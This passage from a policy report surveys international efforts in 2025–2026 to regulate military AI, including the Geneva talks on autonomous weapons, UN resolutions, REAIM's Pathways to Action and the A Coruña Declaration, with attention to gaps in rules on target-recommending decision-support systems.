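Most of the international debate concerns autonomous weapons. The draft text from the Geneva talks includes the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that most states endorsed it, while Israel and India had reservations and the United States denied that the law already requires such control. But even a strong version of the text would not cover programs that only recommend targets.

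Seven countries had proposed negotiating rules for autonomous weapons, but the November 2026 conference agreed only to two more years of talks, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so any country could block the proposal. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of regulation.

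The UN General Assembly has also started a separate discussion of military AI, including decision support. In 2025 the secretary-general reported that states were worried about AI shortening the time for targeting decisions. Only 31 member states had sent him their views, compared with 73 for his earlier report on autonomous weapons, which suggests that governments have thought less about this subject. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal talks, with the United States and Israel among those opposed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation argued the resolution risked leading towards global regulation.

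Those talks took place in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026) writes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. They agreed on none, though most wanted to keep talking.

The most detailed text on decision support is *Pathways to Action*, produced by the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. It says that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, and that the human role should take account of training and fatigue. It also recommends a period of practice before operational use, audit trails, incident reports and reviews after operations. Several of these match the measures that would help most with old records and repeated mistakes. But the document doesn't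 mention a limit on how many files each reviewer handles, a blind second reading, planted mistakes, rejection rates or a fresh check before a strike.

The A Coruña Declaration is also voluntary. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that about a third of the countries at the summit agreed to it on the day. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 states, not including the United States, China, Russia or Israel. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that the declaration had less support than the documents from the two earlier summits and left out three of the five core recommendations of REAIM's own expert commission.

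| Text | Does it cover decision support? | Is it binding? | United States and Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva draft on autonomous weapons | No | No | Oppose regulation |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | No | No | Voted against |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Yes, as part of military AI | No | Voted against |
| *Pathways to Action*, February 2026 | Yes, by name | No | Have not endorsed it |

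In the UN debate in autumn 2026, Pakistan warned that armed forces were already using AI to identify targets. The United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The next REAIM summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.
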